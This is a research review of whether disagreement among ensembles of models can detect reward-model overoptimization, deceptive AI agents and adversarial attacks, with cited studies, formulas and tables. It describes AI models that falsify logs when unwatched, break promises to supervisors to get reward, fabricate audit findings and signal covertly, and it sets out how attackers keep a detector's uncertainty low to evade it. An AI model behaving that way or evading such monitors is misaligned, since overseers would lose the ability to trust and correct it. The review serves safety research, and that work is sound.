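When Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule showed any sign of overoptimization, in which the judge's score falls while the ensemble's score keeps rising. The plain average did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. In RLHF, the cautious rules reduced the problem, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate overoptimization, and that penalty noticeably reduced performance.

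They also measured disagreement directly, as the variance among members. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when a language model trained on the members' average, but rose only 20% when the score included a penalty on variance. Without noise, training on the average nearly tripled the variance. It rose even though the members shared all their pretraining, evidently because the language model was moving towards answers that fooled some members and not others.

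The artificial judge probably explains much of the difference between Coste and colleagues' results and those of Eisenstein and colleagues. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, is right by definition. If it overrates long answers and the smaller models learn to do the same from its labels, that counts as success in the experiment. The worst errors in Eisenstein and colleagues' study were of this kind. Coste and colleagues therefore show that an ensemble of fine-tuned copies can catch errors peculiar to some members, including those made worse by noisy labels, but their method could not detect errors shared with the judge.

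### Disagreement as a guide to ordinary errors

An earlier study of the same type of ensemble had a negative result. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on human comparisons of summaries. Each copy had its own randomly initialized last layer and was trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

They first tested whether they could use disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. At each step, they picked the pair on which the members disagreed most from 16 unlabelled pairs. After 4,096 labels, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. The same was true on summaries of news articles, a surface shift from the online posts used in training.

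Human labels are noisy, so they then replaced the people with a model whose exact probabilities they knew, which let them compare disagreement with true error on each pair. The best rank correlation was 0.36, with 42 members, which explains about 13% of the variance in error. With three members, the correlation fell to 0.25. The ensemble's average confidence was still well calibrated, which again shows that good calibration doesn't imply useful disagreement.

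Gleave and Irving blamed the shared pretraining and suggested training several smaller language models from scratch. They had no separately pretrained models to compare, so this remained a conjecture until Eisenstein and colleagues supplied some evidence. No one has yet shown that separate pretraining would raise the correlation itself.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the rise in variance that Coste and colleagues saw. Gleave and Irving used summaries that nobody had optimized, and most errors on them may have been small. A language model trained against the scores produces more extreme answers, and one member's error on those can be large. An ensemble's disagreement may therefore predict ordinary errors poorly but still rise when optimization exploits some of its members.

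### Adapters, heads and dropout on reward models

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) proposes an ensemble of adapters, which takes much less compute than pretraining each member separately. Because ensemble members may lack diversity, it adds a training term meant to make the adapters differ. But the adapters share one pretrained model, so the evidence from T5 suggests they probably miss some of the errors that separate pretraining exposes. We can't tell how many of those errors the extra term helps expose without a comparison against separately pretrained members.

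*RewardUQ* (2026), the broadest comparison of low-compute methods, covers ensembles of small heads on a frozen language model, ensembles of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout before the last layer, and a linear head with an approximate Bayesian posterior. It uses language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, but tests the LoRA ensembles and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion.

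Each method gives an answer a score and a margin of uncertainty. A comparison counts as confident if the ranges for the two answers don't overlap. If the model gets a share w of comparisons right, with T confidently right and F confidently wrong, its rating is

T / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Suppose a model is right on 80% of comparisons, including 50% where it is confidently right, and is confidently wrong on 5%. Its rating is 0.46. If the confident errors double to 10%, the rating falls to 0.32, so it penalizes the mistakes that a warning system would miss.

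No method was consistently best. The language model's size and prior training mattered most. Heads and the Bayesian layer did badly on a general-purpose language model and much better on one that had already trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. Adapters and dropout depended less on the starting model, because their training also changed the features. This fits the inference from CoinRun that ensemble members with frozen features can disagree only about what those features contain.

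The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, even though it is a single model rather than an ensemble. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. But the test used a fixed set of comparisons, so no language model was optimized for high scores, and it included no ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The results help in choosing among low-compute methods, but they don't show whether any of them would have detected the preference for lists.

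None of these studies includes masked ensembles, snapshot ensembles or BatchEnsemble, so any claim about how these methods handle misgeneralization in reward models has to be extrapolated from other methods.

### Panels of different reward models

If five copies of one architecture share too many errors, a developer could combine reward models from different sources. Afrin and Shihab tested this in their audits by having four reward models from three model families pick the best of 32 answers from each of two small language models. A separate reward model served as the standard of quality.

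By the formula for equivalent independent members, the four panel members were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because noise in the standard of quality looks like shared error. Compared with a single model, the panel gave more realistic scores but did not make much better choices. It reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but reduced the quality lost by choosing the wrong answer by only 10% and 16%.

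The standard of quality is a weakness in most of this research. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that might serve as the standard, and found that the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. On open-ended questions, researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same ensemble depending on which standard they used.

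Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. In a second audit, Afrin and Shihab used a panel of five reward models to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school-level problems. The language model was weak and produced at least one correct attempt for only 44 problems. Of those 44, choosing by the panel's average score gave a correct answer for 12, and using the best single reward model gave nine. Penalizing disagreement gave 13, which is not reliably better than using the average.

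They also tried using disagreement to choose training data. In each of three paired runs, they trained one language model on the prompts the judges disagreed about most and another on random prompts. The first scored 0.023 higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three runs are too few to tell whether the method helps, does nothing or does slight harm.

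## Does disagreement reveal deception and the contexts that invite it?

Unlike a reward model that overrates lists whether or not anyone is checking, a deceptive model behaves well where its overseers can check and differently where it expects to gain by misleading them. Its failures therefore fall on inputs for which nobody has labels. To help detect deception, a developer could run an ensemble of several versions of the acting model and compare what each would do next. Or the developer could run one acting model with an ensemble of detectors, which are classifiers that estimate from the acting model's text or internal values whether it is misleading anyone. A detector that reads internal values is called a probe.

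A small detector has no goals, so it misses a lie only through ordinary error or misgeneralization. But a second version of a deceptive agent may not object to a lie because it would tell the same one.

### Variants of one deceptive model

Suppose an agent has learned to falsify a log when it believes nobody will read it. It has to recognise that nobody is watching and write a plausible entry, and its legitimate work requires much the same abilities. Dropout heavy enough to remove those abilities would probably ruin that work, and lighter dropout would probably leave the deception intact. Adapters fine-tuned on ordinary tasks start from the deceptive model, and their training examples don't cover the situations in which it deceives, so the fine-tuning doesn't correct their behaviour there. All the variants would therefore probably falsify the log. Apparently nobody has tested this argument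 by making such variants of a deceptive model and comparing their actions.

Some evidence suggests that related models share hidden traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a harmless trait involving owls through three lineages of language models. The trait appeared in 100 of 180 answers in the first generation and in only 38 by the tenth. All three lineages still expressed it then, whereas the original model never had in 300 answers. A probe of the models' internal values still found the trait on all twenty test prompts, although each lineage expressed it on only six to nine.

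Related models like these could disagree on a prompt even though they all have the trait, because each shows it only some of the time. Intermittent deception might show up as disagreement in an ensemble approximation, but sampling one model several times might reveal it just as well. Neither method helps if every variant deceives consistently.

Separate pretraining doesn't guarantee different traits either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Two of the traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the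 traits, but deleting the prompts did not. If a team pretrained five models separately and then fine-tuned them all on one teacher's answers, all five could pick up the same unwanted trait.

### The consensus argument

The best-developed theoretical case for ensembles against deception relies on a veto. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that learns to act as a particular person would and asks that person for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. It works as follows:

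1. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the person chooses actions. Each has a posterior weight that depends on how well it predicted the person's past choices.
2. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives.
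4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, it asks the person to act.

If p_k(a) is the probability that hypothesis k gives to action a, then

probability of taking a unasked = min over k of p_k(a),

probability of asking = 1 − Σ min over k of p_k(a),

where the sum runs over all the actions.

Suppose an agent can either file a report or delete a log. Two hypotheses give deletion a probability of 0.9 and 0.8, and a third gives it zero. The agent then files the report 10% of the time, asks for help 90% of the time and never deletes the log on its own. One trustworthy hypothesis can block an action no matter how many deceptive ones favor it. A deceptive hypothesis does no harm while its predictions match the trustworthy one's. If they differ, the agent asks for help, and the person's choice lowers the weight of any hypothesis that predicted it badly.

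This consensus rule is much more sensitive to a single dissenting member than an average is. If 99 of 100 members give an action a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01, their mutual information is only 0.04 nats out of a possible 0.69, so an alarm based on this measure might stay off. The consensus rule would ask for help 98% of the time. It also handles a model that would misbehave only once in a thousand tries. If another member gives the bad action zero probability, the agent never takes that action without asking for help, even though the two members' predictions are almost identical.

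The guarantee has demanding premises. The person's true way of acting must be on the list of hypotheses, which may be infinite but must be countable. The developers must set α a few orders of magnitude below the true hypothesis's starting weight, which they can only estimate. The person must also be available to answer the agent's requests for help. Under these premises, Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests become rare, and they prove a limit on how likely any event becomes under the agent if it would have been unlikely with the person in charge.

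In a small simulation, an agent with 531,441 hypotheses learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The simulation shows that the rule can be practical when a computer can list every hypothesis, but it included no deceptive hypotheses or neural networks.

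### Objections to the consensus argument

Each deep learning training run produces one network, so a consensus of a hundred takes a hundred times as much compute to train and run. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights and doesn't produce a ranked list of hypotheses that could supply the other members. Supporters argue that any method has to consider many hypotheses to find a good one, and that the consensus rule only requires keeping the runners-up. This argument holds for an idealized Bayesian learner but not for gradient descent.

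Building an ensemble from checkpoints of one training run avoids training each member separately. Critics point out that these checkpoints would be similar and the earlier ones worse, so many of the disagreements among them would be useless. There is also no particular reason to expect any checkpoint from the run to be trustworthy. Critics therefore conclude that the members need at least separate random initializations, and doubt that even these would explore enough.

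A trustworthy member must also predict about as well as the others to keep its veto. Suppose a trustworthy hypothesis about an accountant fails to anticipate her switch to new software, while a deceptive one happens to predict it. The trustworthy hypothesis may lose so much weight that it drops out of the group with a veto. Supporters answer that the list should also contain a trustworthy hypothesis that happens to predict the switch, so what matters is the total weight of each kind. This is reasonable for a list of every plausible program, but an ensemble of five networks may contain no such hypothesis.

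Critics also worry that a deceptive hypothesis could trigger a request for help at a chosen moment and use the timing to signal to people outside. Supporters reply that it could do this about once before being removed for its bad prediction, and that choosing one moment out of a million conveys only about 20 bits. Critics don't want to rely on 20 bits being harmless. Such signaling seems a smaller problem than the lack of a trustworthy member, which would remove the protection entirely.

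Cohen's side has never claimed that the idea would be easy to apply to neural networks. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the result, presents asking for help when plausible models disagree as a starting point for practical work. The remaining task is to extract suitably different hypotheses from neural networks, which DivDis and ACE attempt on small classifiers. Asking for help when models disagree has a little practical support. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which deferring to the demonstrator when an ensemble disagreed made an imitator more robust. But the experiment used environments that restart after a failure, and it did not involve deception.

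The theorem also covers only imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, go further and reject the argument that an advanced imitator would become deceptive. Neither result applies to reinforcement learning, which many current agents go through and which can reward behaviour that no person demonstrated. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* proposes a related method for material such as code and pictures, because an ordinary-looking picture of a cat can carry a hidden message that inspection may be unable to find.

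### How many members a veto needs

As with samples from a posterior, five independent draws will usually miss any kind of model that makes up only 1% of the plausible ones. A team needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of including one. Whether this matters depends on which kind of model is rare. If the acting model would deceive in a given context, the alarm can work only if at least one other member would not. If a fraction d of training runs produce a model that would deceive in that context, the probability that n other members would all deceive there is dⁿ.

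| Share of runs that would deceive | Chance that one of four other members objects | Other members needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99.99% | 1 |
| 50% | 94% | 5 |
| 90% | 34% | 29 |
| 99% | 4% | 299 |

A small independent ensemble protects very well against deception that a training process produces rarely and by chance, but it offers almost no protection against deception that the process almost always produces. The figure of 299 also applies when a developer wants to know in advance whether a process ever produces a deceptive model and only 1% of runs do.

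These figures assume that every member is an independent draw. If half of all pretrained models lead to deception and fine-tuning never changes the outcome, at least one of four other separately pretrained members will disagree with a deceptive acting model 94% of the time, but four more adapters on that model's own base never will.

Large ensembles can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose each member independently disagrees with the rest on 1% of harmless inputs. With 299 members, at least one would disagree on 95% of harmless inputs. Reducing that to 5% would require each member to disagree on only about one harmless input in 5,800. Cohen and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by learning from each answer until its leading hypotheses agree, but a fixed monitor that keeps all its members cannot do this.

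### Whether separate runs learn the same unwanted goal

The most useful number would be d, the share of runs that end in deception, but nobody has measured it for a large language model. The best evidence about a possible route to deception concerns reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as an automatic test or a monitor. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly when a grader checks for the right things, then mislead people when the grader is absent or easily fooled.

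Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' wishes can look identical during training. To tell them apart, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured how far the two copies' behaviour differed. They chose fine-tuning over the simpler method of writing the preferences into the prompt because capable models often suspect that such a prompt is a test.

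They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes graders reward finishing | Believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
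|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand condition is the worrying one for an ensemble. If some members were honest and others were reward-seekers that expected a grader to reward honesty, nearly all of them would keep the promise and the alarm would stay off. The members would disagree only when the reward-seekers expected the grader to reward something else. A team would have to test its ensemble in such situations or wait for one to occur.

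The left-hand column is more favorable to snapshots, because the early and late checkpoints behaved quite differently there. But Højmark and colleagues report that before they changed the checkpoints' beliefs, the late one broke its promise at close to the 87% rate and the early one did so far more than 40% of the time. Snapshots from this run might therefore disagree less in ordinary use than the table suggests. The checkpoints were also stages of one reinforcement learning run, not members of a snapshot ensemble trained with a cyclical learning rate.

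All these checkpoints come from a single run, so they don't show whether a second run would have become equally reward-seeking. Comparisons between models give mixed evidence. Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On a question of coding style, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but changed far less in the one based on Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Models from different sources can evidently differ a great deal in how reward-seeking they become. But they also differ in pretraining data, size and training tasks, while the members of an ensemble made from one recipe differ only by chance.

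Theory gives some reason to expect training runs that use the same recipe to converge. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a language model can earn reward either by reasoning about the grader (reward-seeking) or by using task-specific skills. If reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do, training on a wider range of tasks makes it more likely to become the dominant strategy. If the tasks are varied enough, even a model that starts with very little reward-seeking ends up doing it.

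In a simpler version, reward-seeking has a fixed advantage, so selection multiplies its odds by the same factor in every run. Suppose one run in an ensemble starts with reward-seeking in 1% of attempts and another in 0.1%. Once the odds have grown by a factor of 148, the rates are 60% and 13%, and the two models would often disagree. Once the odds have grown by a factor of 22,000, the rates are 99.6% and 95.7%, and most of that difference is gone. Disagreement in this version peaks partway through training and fades as reward-seeking becomes common in both runs, so a team might learn more by comparing separate runs before they finish.

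*Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that neither kind of reasoning benefits from skills learned by the other. A reader also objected that it ignores the downside of extra reasoning, since a habit that only adds reasoning on top of a specific skill might not be worth learning.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and others, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework for describing which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several real training pipelines. *Physics of RL* had called for this kind of quantitative account. If the pressures are strong and the same in every run, the members of an ensemble would acquire the trait together.

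In a small example, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked three internal features while a model trained on school mathematics problems. At first, one feature correlated with high reward, one with low reward and one with neither. These initial correlations helped predict the direction in which a feature changed, but the size and path of the change varied. This suggests that ensemble members fine-tuned from the same checkpoint would start with the same correlations and tend to move in the same direction, while separately pretrained members might not. The starting checkpoint also matters in the toy model in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, where habits that are already common gain the most.

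Different training runs can produce the same type of goal without producing the same goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking belongs to a family of motives that training would favour about equally. One run might produce a model that cares about its grader's approval, and another a model that behaves well so that its developers will keep using it. The two would agree throughout training. In an unmonitored situation they might take different harmful actions, and an ensemble could detect that disagreement. But they might also both conceal the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to detect. The possibility that runs produce different motives makes the last two rows of the earlier table less bleak, but no experiment shows how often this would happen.

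### Ensembles of detectors

Many small probes are affordable, so the limit of five members doesn't apply to detectors. With N independently trained probes whose average estimate is m, the average over all plausible probes exceeds m + t with probability at most

exp(−2Nt²).

If five probes all give a probability of deception near zero, this bound still allows a 41% chance that the average over an unlimited number of probes would exceed 30%. With 300 probes, the chance that the true average exceeds 10% is at most 0.25%. A team can therefore estimate the average output of one kind of probe quite precisely. The probes may still all be wrong, because the bound treats them as independent draws and takes the large model's internal values as given.

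A deception detector trained on human labels could also learn either of two rules: "the report is true" or "a person would believe the report". People label only cases they can judge, and on those cases the two rules give the same answers. They differ when a report fools people, so the labels do not favour the first rule over the second. Five probes with different seeds may all learn the second rule, just as ordinary networks all learned to rely on the background in bird pictures. A badly calibrated detector can still be useful for ranking actions, since a team can review the 1% that look most suspicious. But a probe that has learned what people believe would rank a convincing lie among the least suspicious.

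A test on measurement tampering addresses this problem most directly. In one example, an agent must keep a freezer cold and has access to the thermometers, so it can cool the freezer or only the thermometers. In the labelled cases, good readings occur when the freezer is cold. In the unlabelled cases they may also occur when it isn't, and the detector has to tell which is happening. A method that trains ensemble members to disagree could learn one rule about the freezer and another about the readings, then flag the cases where the rules conflict.

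Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, which selectively rewards disagreement, on a published benchmark of this kind. They report that it performed competitively without using the measurements that might have been tampered with. That is encouraging, because a deceptive agent could control those measurements. But competitive performance isn't the same as a clear advantage, and they describe the experiment as an early application. ACE also needs unlabelled records that include tampering, and rare tampering would be hard for it to find. The result supports training members to disagree, but it provides little evidence about dropout or about probes that differ only in their seeds.

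Apparently, no published test has compared seed-varied probes, probes on separately pretrained models and probes trained to disagree on the same deceptive transcripts to see which group's disagreement predicts the lies that a single probe misses. Suitable test cases exist. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to interview other models and uncover behaviour that researchers had planted in them through hidden instructions. After this training, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. Haiku also learned to find behaviours planted by fine-tuning instead of instructions.

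When Rosu and Wang scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Several auditors trained this way would probably all have learned to exaggerate, and their agreement would have made a false accusation look well supported. Comparing investigations in pairs worked better, but Rosu and Wang also had to include harmless targets in training to keep false alarms low.

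Planted behaviours could show whether detectors disagree about a lie, but they can't be used to estimate the missing value of d, because the researcher who plants a behaviour decides which models have it. If every member of an acting ensemble receives the same hidden instruction, they will probably all follow it, and if only one receives it, the others will probably object. To measure how often members deceive together, researchers would need to train several models by the same process, without planting anything, and test each in situations where its grader rewards something other than what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues' method could be used for this, starting with a few runs from one pretrained model and a few from separate ones.

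## Does disagreement reveal adversarial inputs?

An attacker can search for inputs on which all of an ensemble's members make the same mistake, while a natural input such as a blurred photograph causes this only by accident. Suppose the members all make the same confident mistake on one unfamiliar input in 1,000. If the inputs arise naturally, an alarm based on disagreement misses that mistake but may catch most of the others. An attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one such input, and may need only one.

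The danger also depends on what the opponent knows. An opponent who is unaware of the ensemble looks for an input x′ that resembles an ordinary one and gets a wrong answer. Any effect on disagreement is a side effect. An opponent who knows about the alarm adds a second condition,

D(x′) ≤ τ,

where D is the disagreement and τ is the alarm's threshold. Much of the published support for disagreement comes from tests with unaware opponents, which can't show that an alarm is secure.

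### Why mutual information looked better than entropy

Early results with Monte Carlo dropout were promising. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported that predictive entropy over ten passes could distinguish adversarial images from ordinary test images. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about adversarial images, much as they were about random noise. But according to *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart, 2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten detection methods in 2017, including one based on dropout, and succeeded close to 100% of the time.

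Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, regarded dropout as a partial exception to that failure and asked which measure of uncertainty worked best with it. They assumed that adversarial images lie away from natural ones, where the training data barely constrain the network. Entropy is a poor guide to whether an image lies there, because ambiguous images also raise it and attacks tend to lower it by raising the probability of a wrong class.

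For example, suppose four of five ensemble members give an attacked photograph of a cat a 0.99 probability of showing a dog, and the fifth gives it 0.6. The entropy of their averaged prediction is 0.30, less than half that of an unclear photograph to which all five give 0.5. But the mutual information is 0.12 for the attacked photograph and zero for the unclear one, so only mutual information ranks the attacked photograph as more suspicious.

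However, mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. If an attack raises the average probability of the wrong class to 0.999, entropy falls to 0.008, and mutual information can be no higher than that.

Smith and Gal tested the measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer and applied dropout only to the part they retrained, so all the ensemble members shared the pretrained features. They made 20 passes per image. The task was to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean and randomly noisy ones. The table gives the detector's AUROC for the weaker of two attack strengths.

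| Attack | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Many small steps | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Many small steps with momentum | 0.048 | 0.657 |

An AUROC of 0.071 means that the network was usually less uncertain about attacked photographs than about the others. Flagging photographs with unusually low entropy would have scored 0.929 on the same test, better than mutual information, but an attacker who knew about this method could aim for a normal level of confidence instead.

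Smith and Gal's attack success rates suggest that dropout networks are no harder to attack than ordinary ones, although the paper concludes that they are. Attacks succeeded more often with dropout switched on in all six comparisons. The many-step attack changed the label in 90% of cases with dropout on and 76% with it off.

### Confident gaps between the digits

Smith and Gal also looked for images about which dropout should have been uncertain but wasn't. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to represent each handwritten digit by two numbers. Each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, so they could reconstruct images from points across the plane and measure the classifier's uncertainty about each one.

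Near the real digits, the uncertainty was reasonable. Farther away, the map had holes where the classifier was confident about nonsense images, including a shapeless one that it labelled a "2". Smith and Gal suggest that dropout samples only models close to one solution, so an attack can exploit inputs to which that solution wrongly assigns high confidence.

They then trained several dropout networks from different starting weights and pooled all their passes. Even a small ensemble filled in some of the holes, which fits the argument for independent training. But the evidence is a picture of handwritten digits, and they neither reported detection rates for the pooled ensemble nor attacked it.

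### What remained after the code was corrected

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the code behind the reported advantage of mutual information and found three problems: test images influenced one another's processing, the noisy images were badly cropped, and one step of the calculation was applied twice. After these were corrected, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

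Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on images of digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 classes, half of them clean and half attacked. The system refused the images it was most uncertain about. Its score was its accuracy on the rest, averaged over refusal rates from 0% to 99%. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random refusal scores 50%, and a detector that refuses all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

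| Images and method | Single-step attack on the answer | Stronger attack on the answer | Stronger attack on answer and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Clothing, dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Clothing, near-exact Bayesian sampling | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Digits, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Digits, near-exact Bayesian sampling | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |

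In the middle column, dropout fails against an attack that ignored uncertainty. The network was more confident about the attacked images than the clean ones, so an attacker can evade a detector based on dropout uncertainty without knowing it exists.

Near-exact sampling did better than dropout throughout, and on digits it still beat refusing inputs at random even when the attack targeted uncertainty. The paper's summary that all methods fail, with scores close to the minimum, is therefore too strong for near-exact sampling. A better approximation to the posterior may help, but the networks tested had only about 100,000 parameters. The tests also used total uncertainty instead of disagreement and included no independently trained ensembles.

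Feng and colleagues also showed that an attacker can defeat a detector for inputs that look unfamiliar. They tested a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 on an even mix of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers, which it should reject. The network scored 77.5%, but small changes to the photographs cut the score to 15.3% because it mostly rejected the CIFAR-10 images instead.

Newer papers still report that dropout works as a detector. Uncertainty rose sharply on attacked photographs of faces in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) and on attacked images of landmines in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025). Both papers used standard attacks on the classifier's answer, so their results don't show what would happen if an attacker also tried to keep uncertainty low.

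Training on adversarial images may be a better defence. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this training also makes uncertainty estimates more trustworthy under common attacks.

### Members trained to disagree on perturbed images

Bagnall and colleagues had tried the fourth view's approach in 2017. They trained five small networks together to classify clean images correctly and to disagree on randomly perturbed copies. For N members, the loss was

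(average classification loss on clean images) + λ × (average over pairs of Σ p_n(c) p_m(c) on perturbed images),

where the sum runs over the classes c. The second term is large when two members are confident of the same class, even if that class is correct.

Each member ranks the classes, giving 0 to the most likely, 1 to the next, and so on. The system adds up the ranks for each class and uses the lowest total as its measure of disagreement. If three members put "cat" first and two put it third, the total for "cat" is 4. On CIFAR-10, the system raised an alarm when the lowest total was above 5.

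| CIFAR-10 images | Alarm goes off |
|---|---|
| Clean | 4.6% |
| Harmless random noise | 39.2% |
| Single-step attack | 99.8% |
| Many-step attack | 48.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, with access to the ensemble | 68.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, unaware of the ensemble | 6.4% |

The alarm was sensitive to surface change, as its training would suggest, and went off for more than a third of images with harmless noise. It rarely went off for the unaware attack, partly because many of those images didn't fool the ensemble. But about half did fool it, so 47% of the attacked images were both accepted and misclassified, compared with 30% when the attack had access to the ensemble. The unaware attack also changed the images less than the attack with access did.

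When the many-step attack was optimized for agreement between members as well as a wrong answer, detection fell from 48.8% to 27.1%. However, the ensemble classified more of the accepted images correctly, so the share of attacked images that were accepted and misclassified hardly changed, from 50% to 49%. Making members agree apparently made it harder to make them wrong. This is mildly encouraging for training members to disagree, though a failure rate of about half is still high. The lower detection rate would also help an attacker who expects to be blocked after a few alarms.

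### Why errors transfer between separately trained models

Independent training would be a strong defence if each network had its own weaknesses. Suppose an attack fools each of five networks 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, it fools a majority 16% of the time and all five only 0.24% of the time. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that when members fail independently, a majority vote's chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of members, and gives similar bounds for correlated failures.

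Adversarial errors often transfer, so an input made to fool one model also fools others. This can happen even when the models have different architectures and separately sampled training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to brittle features, which are patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. Suppose a faint texture is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Two networks trained separately on such photographs may both learn to use the texture, and adding it to a photograph of a dog could then fool both.

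Another explanation is geometric. A model's decision boundary separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes measurements in which two models' boundaries were, on average, closer to each other than either was to the inputs. A change large enough to carry an input across one boundary therefore often carries it across the other.

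A theoretical result from 2026 suggests why disagreement would miss such changes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses models that fit their training data exactly. In the linear case, the variance between members at an input x is

α² ‖P x‖²,

where P x is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training data and α is the scale of the random starting weights. Halving that scale cuts the disagreement to a quarter, although the data are the same. The formula also implies that changing a brittle feature already present in the training data leaves P x unchanged and so adds no disagreement, however wrong the answer becomes. This is an inference from the linear case, and real networks are more complicated.

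Even ensembles of separately pretrained models have this weakness, because their members can learn the same brittle features from the same text or images. Cheap ensembles should be at least as vulnerable.

Even mixing different kinds of model may not be enough. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors on inputs made to fool other models. The ensembles had an average balanced accuracy of 0.87, lower than that of some single models.

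Developers can train ensemble members to resist each other's adversarial inputs. *Learning from Peers* (2025) reports that its version of this training reduced the success of attacks transferred between members on the CIFAR datasets more than earlier versions did. But the goal was to classify attacked images correctly, not to use disagreement as an alarm. Apparently nobody has compared the disagreement of adapters, snapshots, masked ensembles and separately pretrained models when the attacker knows about the alarm.

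### Detecting attacks on language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it should refuse. Developers often stack several safeguards against jailbreaks, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, and their failures have correlation φ, both fail on

p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

of them. When each lets through 20%, both fail 4% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 13.6% of the time at a correlation of 0.6. The second safeguard then disagrees with the first on only 32% of the attacks that the first misses, instead of 80%.

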